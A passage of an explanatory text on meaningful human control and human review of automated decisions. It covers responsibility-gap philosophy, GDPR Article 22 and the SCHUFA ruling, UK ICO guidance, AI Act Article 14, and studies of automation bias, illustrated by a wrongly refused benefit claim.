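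One person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets both requirements. The same could easily happen with benefits. The supplier's designer knows that a cut-off of 70 will catch some sound claims and expects officials to clear them, while the officials accept that checking is their job but believe that a score of 74 is nearly conclusive.

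Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, and is to blame because of that control. The same is true of an agency that deliberately sets its software to refuse people who qualify.

### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons a system should follow. They may be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange these reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what the system does. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the action, such as a driver's intention to steer right. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely, are more general and take effect through proximal ones. A company's plans and a society's traffic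 laws are more distal still. Because a car can respond to all of these, several people and institutions can control it at once.

The main example is a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. The car responded to the driver's proximal, or immediate, intentions. It would have stopped if he had braked, and it drove itself because he had let it. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car could not serve that intention once he stopped paying attention. A car that detected his inattention and pulled over would have been more automated and also, on this account, under more human control. More automation therefore need not mean less human control.

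At the benefits agency, the official's wish to check a tax record is a proximal reason. The manager's wish to clear the day's claims is more distal, and so is the minister's savings target. The statute's purpose, to pay people who qualify, is probably the most distal of all. This scale identifies who might be in control but can't establish who ought to be. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a sample rule under which a system follows the most proximal reason that doesn't conflict with a more distal one. Here, the statute's purpose would override the savings target, but the target would override an official's wish to take longer over a difficult file. They do not defend the rule as generally correct and leave the choice of which reasons a system should follow to moral and political argument.

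The word "reasons" is also ambiguous. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes the reasons that actually move people from the reasons that ought to move them, and argues that control requires tracking the reasons that ought to. If it required tracking the reasons that actually move people, software that refuses valid claims because a minister wants savings would meet this requirement. Veluwenkamp's reading avoids that result, but makes it harder to say that the commander in the unlawful attack had control, which was the natural explanation of why the commander is to blame.

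### One refusal under three arrangements

The woman's claim, in which a payment was counted twice, was refused. Whether anyone had meaningful control over the refusal depends on how the agency has arranged the work.

Suppose the official has an hour for the file, can open the claimant's tax record and can award the benefit. The software on its own responds to the record and not to the claimant's income, as the wolf program responded to snow. But the official is part of the arrangement, and an official who checks the record will find the duplicate and award the benefit, so the tracking condition is met. The tracing condition is also met if the agency has told officials how and why scores go wrong. Both conditions still hold if the official refuses the claimant without opening the record, because they concern what the arrangement makes possible. The official had the control that responsibility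 requires and can be blamed for not using it. However, if the agency has described the scores as practically certain, tracing may fail even with this much time and authority.

**A reviewer who may only confirm.** Suppose that the official can see the tax record but has no way to change the result on the screen. Tracking fails, because the applicant will be refused whatever the official finds. The 2018 wording of the tracing condition requires understanding and moral awareness, and a powerless official could have both. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, add that the person must be able to do what the role demands. This official cannot, so tracing also fails on the later wording, unless somebody further up meets the condition, such as the manager who removed the option to override. The later wording is better, since otherwise an agency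 could meet the condition by employing someone who is well informed but powerless.

Finally, suppose that letters go out automatically, with no reviewer. A manager has compared the software's results with careful decisions on several thousand old claims, found that it wrongly refuses 1% of eligible people, accepted that error rate and agreed to answer for it. Tracing can hold here even though no one has seen the woman's file. Whether tracking holds depends on which claims one looks at. The results mostly follow entitlement across all claims, but tracking fails for the woman because the software adds her kind of payment twice, so the results for people with that payment don't depend on whether they qualify.

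A good average therefore isn't enough, as the husky in the snow shows. The manager also needs to know which groups the errors fall on, and a manager who never asked has a weaker claim to understand the system. A manager who knew about the duplicate payments and went ahead anyway had control over a bad result, much as the commander did. That manager is very unlike Matthias's helpless lift-maker, though how far a decision to deploy makes someone responsible for later harm is a larger question.

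### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing are hard to apply directly when designing a system, so *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four more practical properties. It illustrates them with automated cars and software that scores video job interviews.

| Property | What it requires | What it could mean at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
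| An explicit moral domain | A statement of where the system may operate, covering what it ought to do as well as what it can do, and limits that keep it there | No automatic recommendation where the tax record is known to be unreliable |
| Compatible representations | People and software share a workable picture of the task and of each other's limits | "Income" means the same in the software as in the law, and officials know how often a score of 74 is wrong |
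| Ability and authority to match responsibility | People answer only for what they have the power and the means to control | Officials who answer for refusals can check the file and override the result |
| Links from actions to people | Those whose decisions shape the system know their responsibility, and others can trace an outcome back to those decisions | A record of who chose 70, and why |

The third property is the most useful for judging a reviewer's position. It follows a principle from research on human-machine systems that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who has the final say but merely signs off the software's recommendations. An official with eighty claims a day also has authority without ability. The official who may only confirm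 lacks the authority as well.

But an agency could satisfy this ordering by expecting less of its officials. If it tells them that they answer only for clicking promptly, their responsibility matches their power and nobody is responsible for the rest. The fourth property is a partial safeguard, because someone tracing the refusal backwards would at least reach the cut-off and the staffing budget. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that it may be stricter than the original tracing condition. They consider all four properties necessary for control but not sufficient, and they don't say how much of each is enough.

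### Whether there is a gap at all

Some philosophers think the problem is exaggerated. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Nobody is to blame, and society accepts this as long as engineers keep the risk as low as feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. They would treat autonomous machines the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers shouldn't settle it alone. The difficulty is worse in a chain of choices, because each level can take reasonable care by its own standards while relying on the next to catch what it misses.

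In 2021 the philosopher Daniel Tigard denied that technology creates a responsibility gap. On his view, holding people responsible is a flexible practice with several forms, and people can adapt it to new kinds of technology as they have before. When blame is inappropriate, they can still demand an explanation or insist that someone put things right. This fits the benefit refusal quite well, since the agency can explain the refusal and pay her even if nobody is to blame. But people can also use a flexible practice to hold the wrong person responsible. The minister, the designer, the manager and the official could each give part of an explanation, and Tigard's view doesn't determine which of them owes it.

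John Danaher accepts that there are responsibility gaps, and argued in 2022 that some are welcome. Many moral choices are tragic, in that every option wrongs or fails someone. People cope by pretending that the choice was easy, passing it to somebody else, or making it and living with the distress. Passing it to a machine may spare everyone that distress, but only if they accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result. The idea has some appeal when two families equally need the one free emergency flat. It does not excuse the agency for counting a payment twice, because there was a right answer. Even with the flat, somebody has to decide how the software weighs children against illness or time on the waiting list. That person now makes the tragic choice for every family at once, and may not realise that it is tragic.

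Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that both sides have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, none of which requires a machine that learns:

- **Culpability.** Something goes wrong that people could have avoided, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- **Moral accountability.** People can't explain their own part in what happened, like an official who can't tell the woman why she scored 74, or a doctor who can't give a patient the grounds for a diagnosis.
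- **Public accountability.** Citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, for instance because a private supplier made the relevant choices and won't disclose them.
- **Active responsibility.** People don't recognise a duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to carry it out, like a designer who believes that wrongful refusals are the agency's concern.

Separating these gaps helps because a remedy for one may do little for the others. A no-fault compensation scheme would pay the woman, but it wouldn't oblige anybody to explain the refusal or give the designer much reason to look for errors. Software that displays its calculations would help the official explain the score, but not if the agency still allows six minutes a file. Blame doesn't always require explanation. A manager who knowingly releases a system that nobody can predict may be culpable for doing so.

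Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's clearest example of how this works across several levels is a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018. An Uber test car, in automated mode with a human operator on board, killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the operator, who could have braked. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the car was also responding to more distal reasons: Uber wanted to test unfinished features on public roads, and the state's authorities allowed this to attract technology companies. They conclude that Uber and the authorities seem to share some of the blame and owe the victim's family and the public an explanation.

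This is fairer than stopping at the person nearest the brake, but it doesn't settle how large each person's share of responsibility is. It also sets a low bar for counting as a controller. The minister's savings target is one of the reasons the benefits software serves, yet the minister may know nothing about scores or tax records and would fail the tracing condition. The designer understands the scores but may have had no say in how the agency uses them. When control is spread over several levels, there may be no overlap between the people whose reasons the system follows and the people who understand it, and mapping everyone's reasons won't by itself identify one person who can answer for the result.

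## When human review makes a decision legally human

If a claimant wants to challenge the refusal of her housing benefit, the test under data protection law is whether a person took a real part in that decision. This is narrower than the question of who had meaningful human control over it, which she doesn't have to establish. The result determines which rules the agency had to follow and what she can now demand from it, but not who is to blame.

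### Article 22 of the GDPR

In the European Union, the test comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention. Refusing housing benefit has a legal effect because the law entitles people who qualify to the money.

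In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU read Article 22 of the GDPR as a "prohibition in principle" on solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Although the article is worded as a right, an organisation can therefore break the rule even if nobody complains. It may leave such a decision to a machine only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

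An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify a fully automated decision must let the person ask for human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, the statute must provide safeguards, and the court held that these must include at least the same three rights. A benefits agency in the EU can therefore lawfully refuse claims with no official involved, as long as the legislature has authorised this and given claimants those rights.

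A decision therefore falls outside Article 22 if an official takes a real part in it before it goes out. When an official looks at the claim again because the woman objected, that review is a safeguard under Article 22, and the refusal she objected to was still an automated decision. An agency can't show that a human made the original decision by pointing to its appeals team.

European data protection authorities have long held that a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies what the software produces and has no actual influence on the result. Otherwise, an agency could avoid the ban by having an employee click a button. The authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and to consider all the relevant data. These requirements go beyond the text of Article 22, which does not define "solely", and a lawyer could argue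 on a literal reading that a decision is not solely automated if an employee approves it without checking it. But the authorities' reading better fits the ban's purpose, which the court describes as protecting people against the particular risks of automated processing. The woman runs the same risk from a payment counted twice whether or not an official clicks "refuse" without looking.

### The SCHUFA case

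*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency at its centre. SCHUFA produces scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. It does this by placing them in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group did. It sells these scores to banks and other businesses but does not lend money itself.

A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She took the matter to an administrative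 court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The court went through the conditions in Article 22. The regulation doesn't define "decision", and the court took the word to be broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score. Nobody disputed that software alone had produced the score. Its effect on OQ was less obvious, because banks, not SCHUFA, turn down loan applications. The court relied on a finding by the Wiesbaden judges that banks almost always did so when a consumer's score was too low. It held that if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, the score already affects the person significantly. So in law, SCHUFA had made a decision about OQ when it calculated her score.

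The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have that duty, but it could not give OQ the explanation because lenders generally don't know how the agency arrives at its scores. The court thought this would make it easy to get round Article 22.

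Lölfing and Boardman note in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that, after the ruling, a credit agency itself engages in automated decision-making if lenders rely heavily on its scores. It therefore needs one of the three exceptions. Germany has a statute on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden judges doubted that it provides an exception, because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The Court of Justice left that question to them.

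The ruling matters for any decision made in stages because the court placed the legal decision at the stage that settled the outcome rather than the stage that announced it. The court never examined what happened inside the bank. On its reasoning, whether a loan officer read OQ's whole file would make no difference to SCHUFA's position if a low score nearly always led to a refusal. A process that ends in a human decision can therefore also contain an earlier automated one.

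### How strongly is "strongly"?

The court did not say how much a lender must rely on a score for the decision to count as automated. Refusing low scorers in "almost all cases" was enough, but it is unclear whether refusing 60% of them would be.

A refusal rate is also poor evidence of reliance. Suppose a bank's staff examine applicants' payslips and debts without seeing their scores, and refuse 97% of those who scored badly. These refusals agree with the scores but were made without using them. To tell agreement from reliance, a court would have to know what a bank does when the score and the rest of the file support different decisions. This test resembles the tracking condition for meaningful human control, which also depends on what would happen if the facts were different.

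Nathan Genicot points out in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the same score could be a decision when one bank buys it and not when another does, because one treats it as a cut-off and the other as one factor among several. The credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it can't know how banks, employers or insurers will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and mentions American law, under which agencies must disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the use. This would be much easier to apply, but the American rule only requires disclosure. Under Article 22 the agency would also need an exception for every score it produced, including scores that a lender barely considered.

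Genicot expects the ruling to reach any public or private body that passes a score to another. If the tax authority rated claimants for fraud risk and the benefits agency refused nearly everyone with a high rating, the tax authority might be making the automated decisions. The woman's case is different, because the agency runs the software itself and can't blame an outside scorer. The court's logic seems to allow her score of 74 to count as the decision if officials almost always refuse claimants who score above 70. However, the court's worry about a missing explanation applies less when one organisation has both the score and the duty to explain it.

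### What the person can find out

In 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-203/22 on what such an explanation must contain. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. The score that Dun & Bradstreet then disclosed to her contradicted this assessment, as it suggested that her credit was very good.

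The Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her an algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna had thought that the firm should instead hand over the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

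At the benefits agency, that could mean telling the woman that she would have scored below 70 if her recorded income had been £200 a month lower. She could then compare her recorded income with her payslips and might well spot the duplicate. But she would not learn from this who set the threshold at 70, or why. The court was concerned with her ability to contest her own result, and the ruling gives her little help in questioning a choice made at an earlier stage.

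Companies can no longer refuse to give a customer information just by citing trade secrets. If a firm believes the information is protected, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. Under the ruling, a country can't adopt a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets, as Austria did.

The right to this explanation depends on the decision being automated, which gives an agency an incentive to add a reviewer. If the agency persuades a court that the reviewer's part was real, it escapes both the ban and the duty under this rule to explain the software's logic. The woman may know no more about her score than before. She could still ask for her data, and public law may require the agency to give reasons, but she could have fewer rights with a mediocre reviewer than with none.

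### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU data law. It would rewrite Article 22 to list the circumstances in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. Those circumstances would be the three existing exceptions, so some of the change is in presentation. But an organisation could treat automation as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made the decision. Regulators now expect a bank to show that no less intrusive method would work. Under the proposal, it would no longer matter that the bank could have employed loan officers.

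EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection bodies were milder and asked for clarification to make the changes meaningful and legally sound, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, appear to have been unconvinced. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that seemed to drop the new structure for Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes what that position says about the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention automated decisions. Talks can't start until the European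 Parliament has its own position, which should be in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two institutions agree on a text.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed Article 22 more drastically. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu (2026) in *Automated decision-making*.

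Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". British law now makes explicit what European regulators had to read into "solely". Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data or rely on one particular legal basis, a list of pre-approved public interest purposes. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about the decisions it has made about them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement, which is a considerable power because the restrictions and safeguards depend on that definition.

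The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has described the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). This changes the legal consequences of a token review. In the EU, an agency whose officials simply click to approve the algorithm's output has probably broken the law unless one of the exceptions applies. In the UK, the agency may usually go ahead, but it owes the claimant the four safeguards and may be failing to provide them because it believes a human made the decision.

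Benefit claims often involve sensitive data. If the woman's file records a disability and the software uses that information, the agency needs either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest condition combined with a contract or legal authority.

### The regulator's five criteria

On 31 March 2026 the regulator published draft guidance on how to apply these articles. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives a non-exhaustive list of five things that meaningful involvement requires of the reviewer.

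| The reviewer should | An official with six minutes for each claim |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can really affect the outcome | Yes, if no letter goes out before the click |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes, if the screen offers an override |
| Have the discretion and authority to change it | Doubtful, if a manager reverses every override |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Only if the agency has explained how scores go wrong |
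| Take account of the data and factors behind the decision | Unlikely, if the double payment shows only in the tax record |

The reviewer has to meet these criteria in every case. The ICO rejects occasional spot checks because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. If an agency's supervisors carefully examine one refusal in twenty, the agency has still made the other nineteen automatically. Spot checks may still help find faults in the software.

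The reviewer must also come in before the agency applies the decision to the person, while it can still be changed. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO treats this as a decision without meaningful human involvement. By the same reasoning, an agency that sends refusals by default and lets a supervisor recall them afterwards is making automated decisions, even though the supervisor is on the loop and may be conscientious.

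Human involvement in designing the system does not count either. The ICO reasons that design happens long before any real decision, so the designer cannot directly influence a specific outcome. A clerk who only types in the data is not meaningfully involved either. Most of the people in the chain behind the refusal, from the designer who chose 70 to the manager who bought the software, therefore cannot make it a human decision in this legal sense, whatever their moral responsibility.

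A decision can meet the philosophical test for meaningful human control but fail the legal test for meaningful human involvement. An official who has the time and power to put a claim right, but refuses it without reading it, still has meaningful human control over the refusal. Legally, the refusal had no meaningful human involvement, because the official did not consider the relevant data. A decision can therefore be solely automated in law even though a particular person is morally responsible for it. An organisation that wants to avoid Article 22A needs its reviewers to consider the relevant data, not just to be able to.

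One of the ICO's examples sets a lower bar than the criteria suggest. An automated clocking-in system reports how many times an employee has been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But a manager who only rereads the clock's records can check little more than the count, and won't find out that the clock was wrong or that the trains weren't running. If "the relevant data" means whatever the machine recorded, an official could meet the test by confirming only that a recorded number is above a threshold, such as 74 against 70.

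The criteria also cover favourable decisions. The ICO lists approving access to a benefit, as well as refusing it, among decisions with a legal effect. In the invented example of an agency with 100,000 claims, the software passed 93,500 with no human check. Under the draft, those payments are probably automated decisions too, which would entitle the claimants to the same safeguards. Few would probably contest a payment, but someone who received too little might want to.

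### Simple rules and human decisions

Before it considers human involvement, the ICO also asks whether the system made a decision at all. It says a system does so only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. If a person set a simple rule in advance and the machine merely applies it, the person made the decision.

The regulator illustrates this with a business that decides which payment cards to accept. When its terminal then takes some cards and rejects others, it is not making a judgment about the customer. By contrast, a lettings platform that blocks a lease after examining someone's rental history, landlords' ratings, payments and behaviour has made a judgment about that person, and therefore a decision.

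These cases are too far apart to show where the line falls. Rejecting a card would rarely affect anybody significantly, so the rules on automated decisions would not apply to it anyway. The hard cases are rules that are both simple and important. Consider four versions of the benefits software:

1. It refuses anyone who declares an income above £2,000 a month.
2. It refuses anyone whose tax record shows an income above £2,000 a month.
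3. It refuses anyone whose declared income and tax record differ by more than £100.
4. It turns the difference into a score, adds points for late forms and recent moves, and refuses anyone above 70.

Version 1 looks like the payment cards, and version 4 looks more like the lettings platform. A human wrote every line of all four versions, and version 4 is only a longer rule, but it is closer to an evaluation because it combines several facts into an assessment of how trustworthy the claimant seems. Version 3 could be classed either way. The woman's software, which turns a mismatch into a score, falls between versions 3 and 4 and would probably count as analysing her information.

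The distinction has some merit. Someone who sets an income limit has settled in advance what will happen to everybody above it, and can defend that choice in public. The GDPR's recitals also give the distinction some support, since they describe automated decisions as ones "evaluating personal aspects" of someone. Without some such distinction, every automatic opening of a barrier for a season ticket would count as an automated decision.

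But a rule has to be applied to facts. Under version 2, a person decided that claims above £2,000 should fail, but the software alone determined that this woman's income was above £2,000, using a record that counted one payment twice. She needs a human to look at her case as much as someone scored by a complex model does, yet she would have a weaker right to one. The requirement that a decision affect people significantly already excludes payment cards and barriers, so the extra distinction mostly removes protection where it would matter. It could also exempt much of the system-level bureaucracy that Bovens and Zouridis described, in which computers apply detailed rules to student grants and speeding fines. The ICO may not intend this, since it lists fines and tax liabilities among the decisions with legal effects. The EDPS counts the use of fixed rules as automated decision-making, which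 seems a better approach.

According to the ICO, a person who writes a simple rule has made the decision, while a person who builds a complicated system has no meaningful involvement in its decisions. These statements are consistent because they belong to different stages of the test, but together they give a supplier or an agency a reason to describe its software as a set of simple rules.

The guidance may change. The ICO (2026) took comments on the draft until 29 May and has promised a final version. None seems to have been published as of August 2026, so anyone who relies on the criteria should check whether one has come out since.

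### What the regulator found in recruitment

Along with the guidance, the ICO published a report on automated recruitment, based on conversations with some 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, is that many of the employers that automate their hiring are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Many did not realise this, and so lacked the legally required safeguards.

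When a manager interviews the finalists for a job, people regard the appointment as a human decision. But if software has already rejected 900 of 1,000 applicants, no manager took part in those 900 decisions, and the later interviews are irrelevant to the people it rejected.

SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that the employers spoke to the ICO voluntarily, so the report can't show how common the practice is. Volunteers may well be more confident of their compliance than most employers, so others could be doing worse. The finding is also qualified by the word "likely" and rests on the regulator's own reading of the law. Still, the finding is consistent with the ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) for the new guidance, which mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Mondaq's *UK data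 regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the regulator now expects recruiters to test their tools regularly for bias, with monthly reviews, and to tell applicants that they can challenge a decision and ask for human review.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR and the UK GDPR regulate decisions about individuals, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how providers build high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and the precautions must match the risks.

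In particular, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The provider can build the means for human oversight into the system or specify steps for the deployer to take. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

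A system can meet all these requirements and still produce solely automated decisions. The supplier could provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a large override button, and the agency could then allow six minutes per claim and discourage overrides. The supplier would have met its obligations under Article 14, but the refusals would lack meaningful human involvement. An official can also make a human decision with badly designed software that fails the requirements, by ignoring the screen, opening the paper file and phoning the claimant.

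The Act might not apply to the woman's claim. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules defined by people, and the software used in her case may do only that. As with the ICO's payment cards, the simplest programs attract the least regulation, though they can wrongly refuse people just as more complex ones can.

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, meaning those not part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the final adoption to 29 June 2026. Until the new date, a supplier does not breach Article 14 by selling an agency an AI system that officials have no practical way to override. The agency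 that uses it would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, under which a check by someone who cannot change the outcome does not count as human review.

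## What human reviewers change in practice

The legal test is whether a reviewer had the authority, training and information to change a decision. Whether reviewers who have all of these improve decisions is a separate question, which psychologists have studied for decades, at first mainly in aviation and health care, and more recently with judges, police officers and recruiters. Their results are mixed, partly because "review" can mean very different tasks.

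### What a reviewer is able to change

Chiodo and colleagues define their three kinds of human involvement using the oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. It is an idealised computer that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. In their model, the source is a person. A question is a "real query" only if different answers leave different results possible. For example, a program makes no real queries if it requires an official to tick three boxes but refuses the claim whatever the official ticks.

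Trivial monitoring contains no real queries, an endpoint action has one, at the end, and an involved interaction has more than one, with no fixed limit. A route planner, for example, can show a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the trip with the driver from the start. In principle, the planner could replace twenty yes-or-no questions with a list of about a million routes at the end, one for each combination of answers. The computation would be much the same, but no driver could use such a long list.

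Each arrangement tends to fail differently. Someone who only monitors has little to do, so fatigue and automation bias are likely, and it takes some courage to halt a process that everyone else expects to run. An endpoint action happens only once, so there is no later check to catch a mistake caused by a confusing screen or a lack of time. In an involved interaction, people tire and their biases can build up from one exchange to the next, while the software may adapt to them in ways nobody intended. Frequent exchanges can also look like scrutiny even when no answer changes much.

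Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction but argue that it has an unavoidable drawback. When a human makes one decision at the end, that person's contribution is easy to identify, but the software's earlier work is hidden. Repeated exchanges make the process easier to explain, because each question reveals something about what the software is doing, but they also make it harder to tell whose contribution produced the result. If an official and a program decide a claim over fifteen exchanges, a log can record every answer without showing which one led to the denial. Rerunning the program with one answer changed may not show this either, because the official might then have answered later questions differently.

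Calling unclear attribution "unavoidable" is probably too strong, because many benefit claims depend on a single fact and a log will show who entered it. The official who approved a score of 74 without seeing the tax record is also easy to identify, but this is less useful than it sounds because that official contributed very little.

The type of human oversight can also change in practice. Chiodo and colleagues describe the scoring in the SCHUFA case as an endpoint action that reverted to trivial monitoring. Lenders were free to depart from the score but almost never did. Empirical research would be needed to establish whether this is typical.

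### Reviewers in experiments

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public, recruited online, to read descriptions of criminal defendants and predict how likely each was to fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's prediction. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, participants who saw the prediction were more accurate than those who didn't, but significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, though its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

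The participants were more accurate with the algorithm than without it, but less accurate than the algorithm alone. Whether a reviewer improves accuracy therefore depends on whether the agency would otherwise rely on officials alone or on the algorithm alone. But these participants could not find out anything about a defendant beyond the description on the screen, and an official who can phone a claimant has more to contribute.

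People also seem poor at choosing when to intervene. In the online experiment behind Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones. Letting them adjust the recommendations raised this share by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the final decisions worse. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites the experiment's finding that participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. The EDPS describes a similar problem among experts. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

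Still, reviewers don't simply follow algorithms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, again found no such automation bias. But participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this effect of stereotypes. It took place shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect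 that the scandal had made officials more alert.

*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested a mock crime-prediction system with Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own judgment, and explanations of the recommendations did not affect their trust. An officer like this may well reject a bad recommendation, but is just as likely to reject a sound one that contradicts a prejudice.

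In newer work on hiring, biased advice had a much larger effect. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen candidates for 16 occupations, using simulated AI recommendations. With no AI or neutral AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI preferred one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias dropped by only 13% among people who first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal subconscious bias.

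### Professionals and discriminatory advice

The largest recent European study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

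About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" model, which used neither attribute. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were just as likely to follow the generic model, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. On their own, they had favoured women. The fair model removed that preference but did not reduce bias over nationality. The generic model led them to discriminate against both women and Italians.

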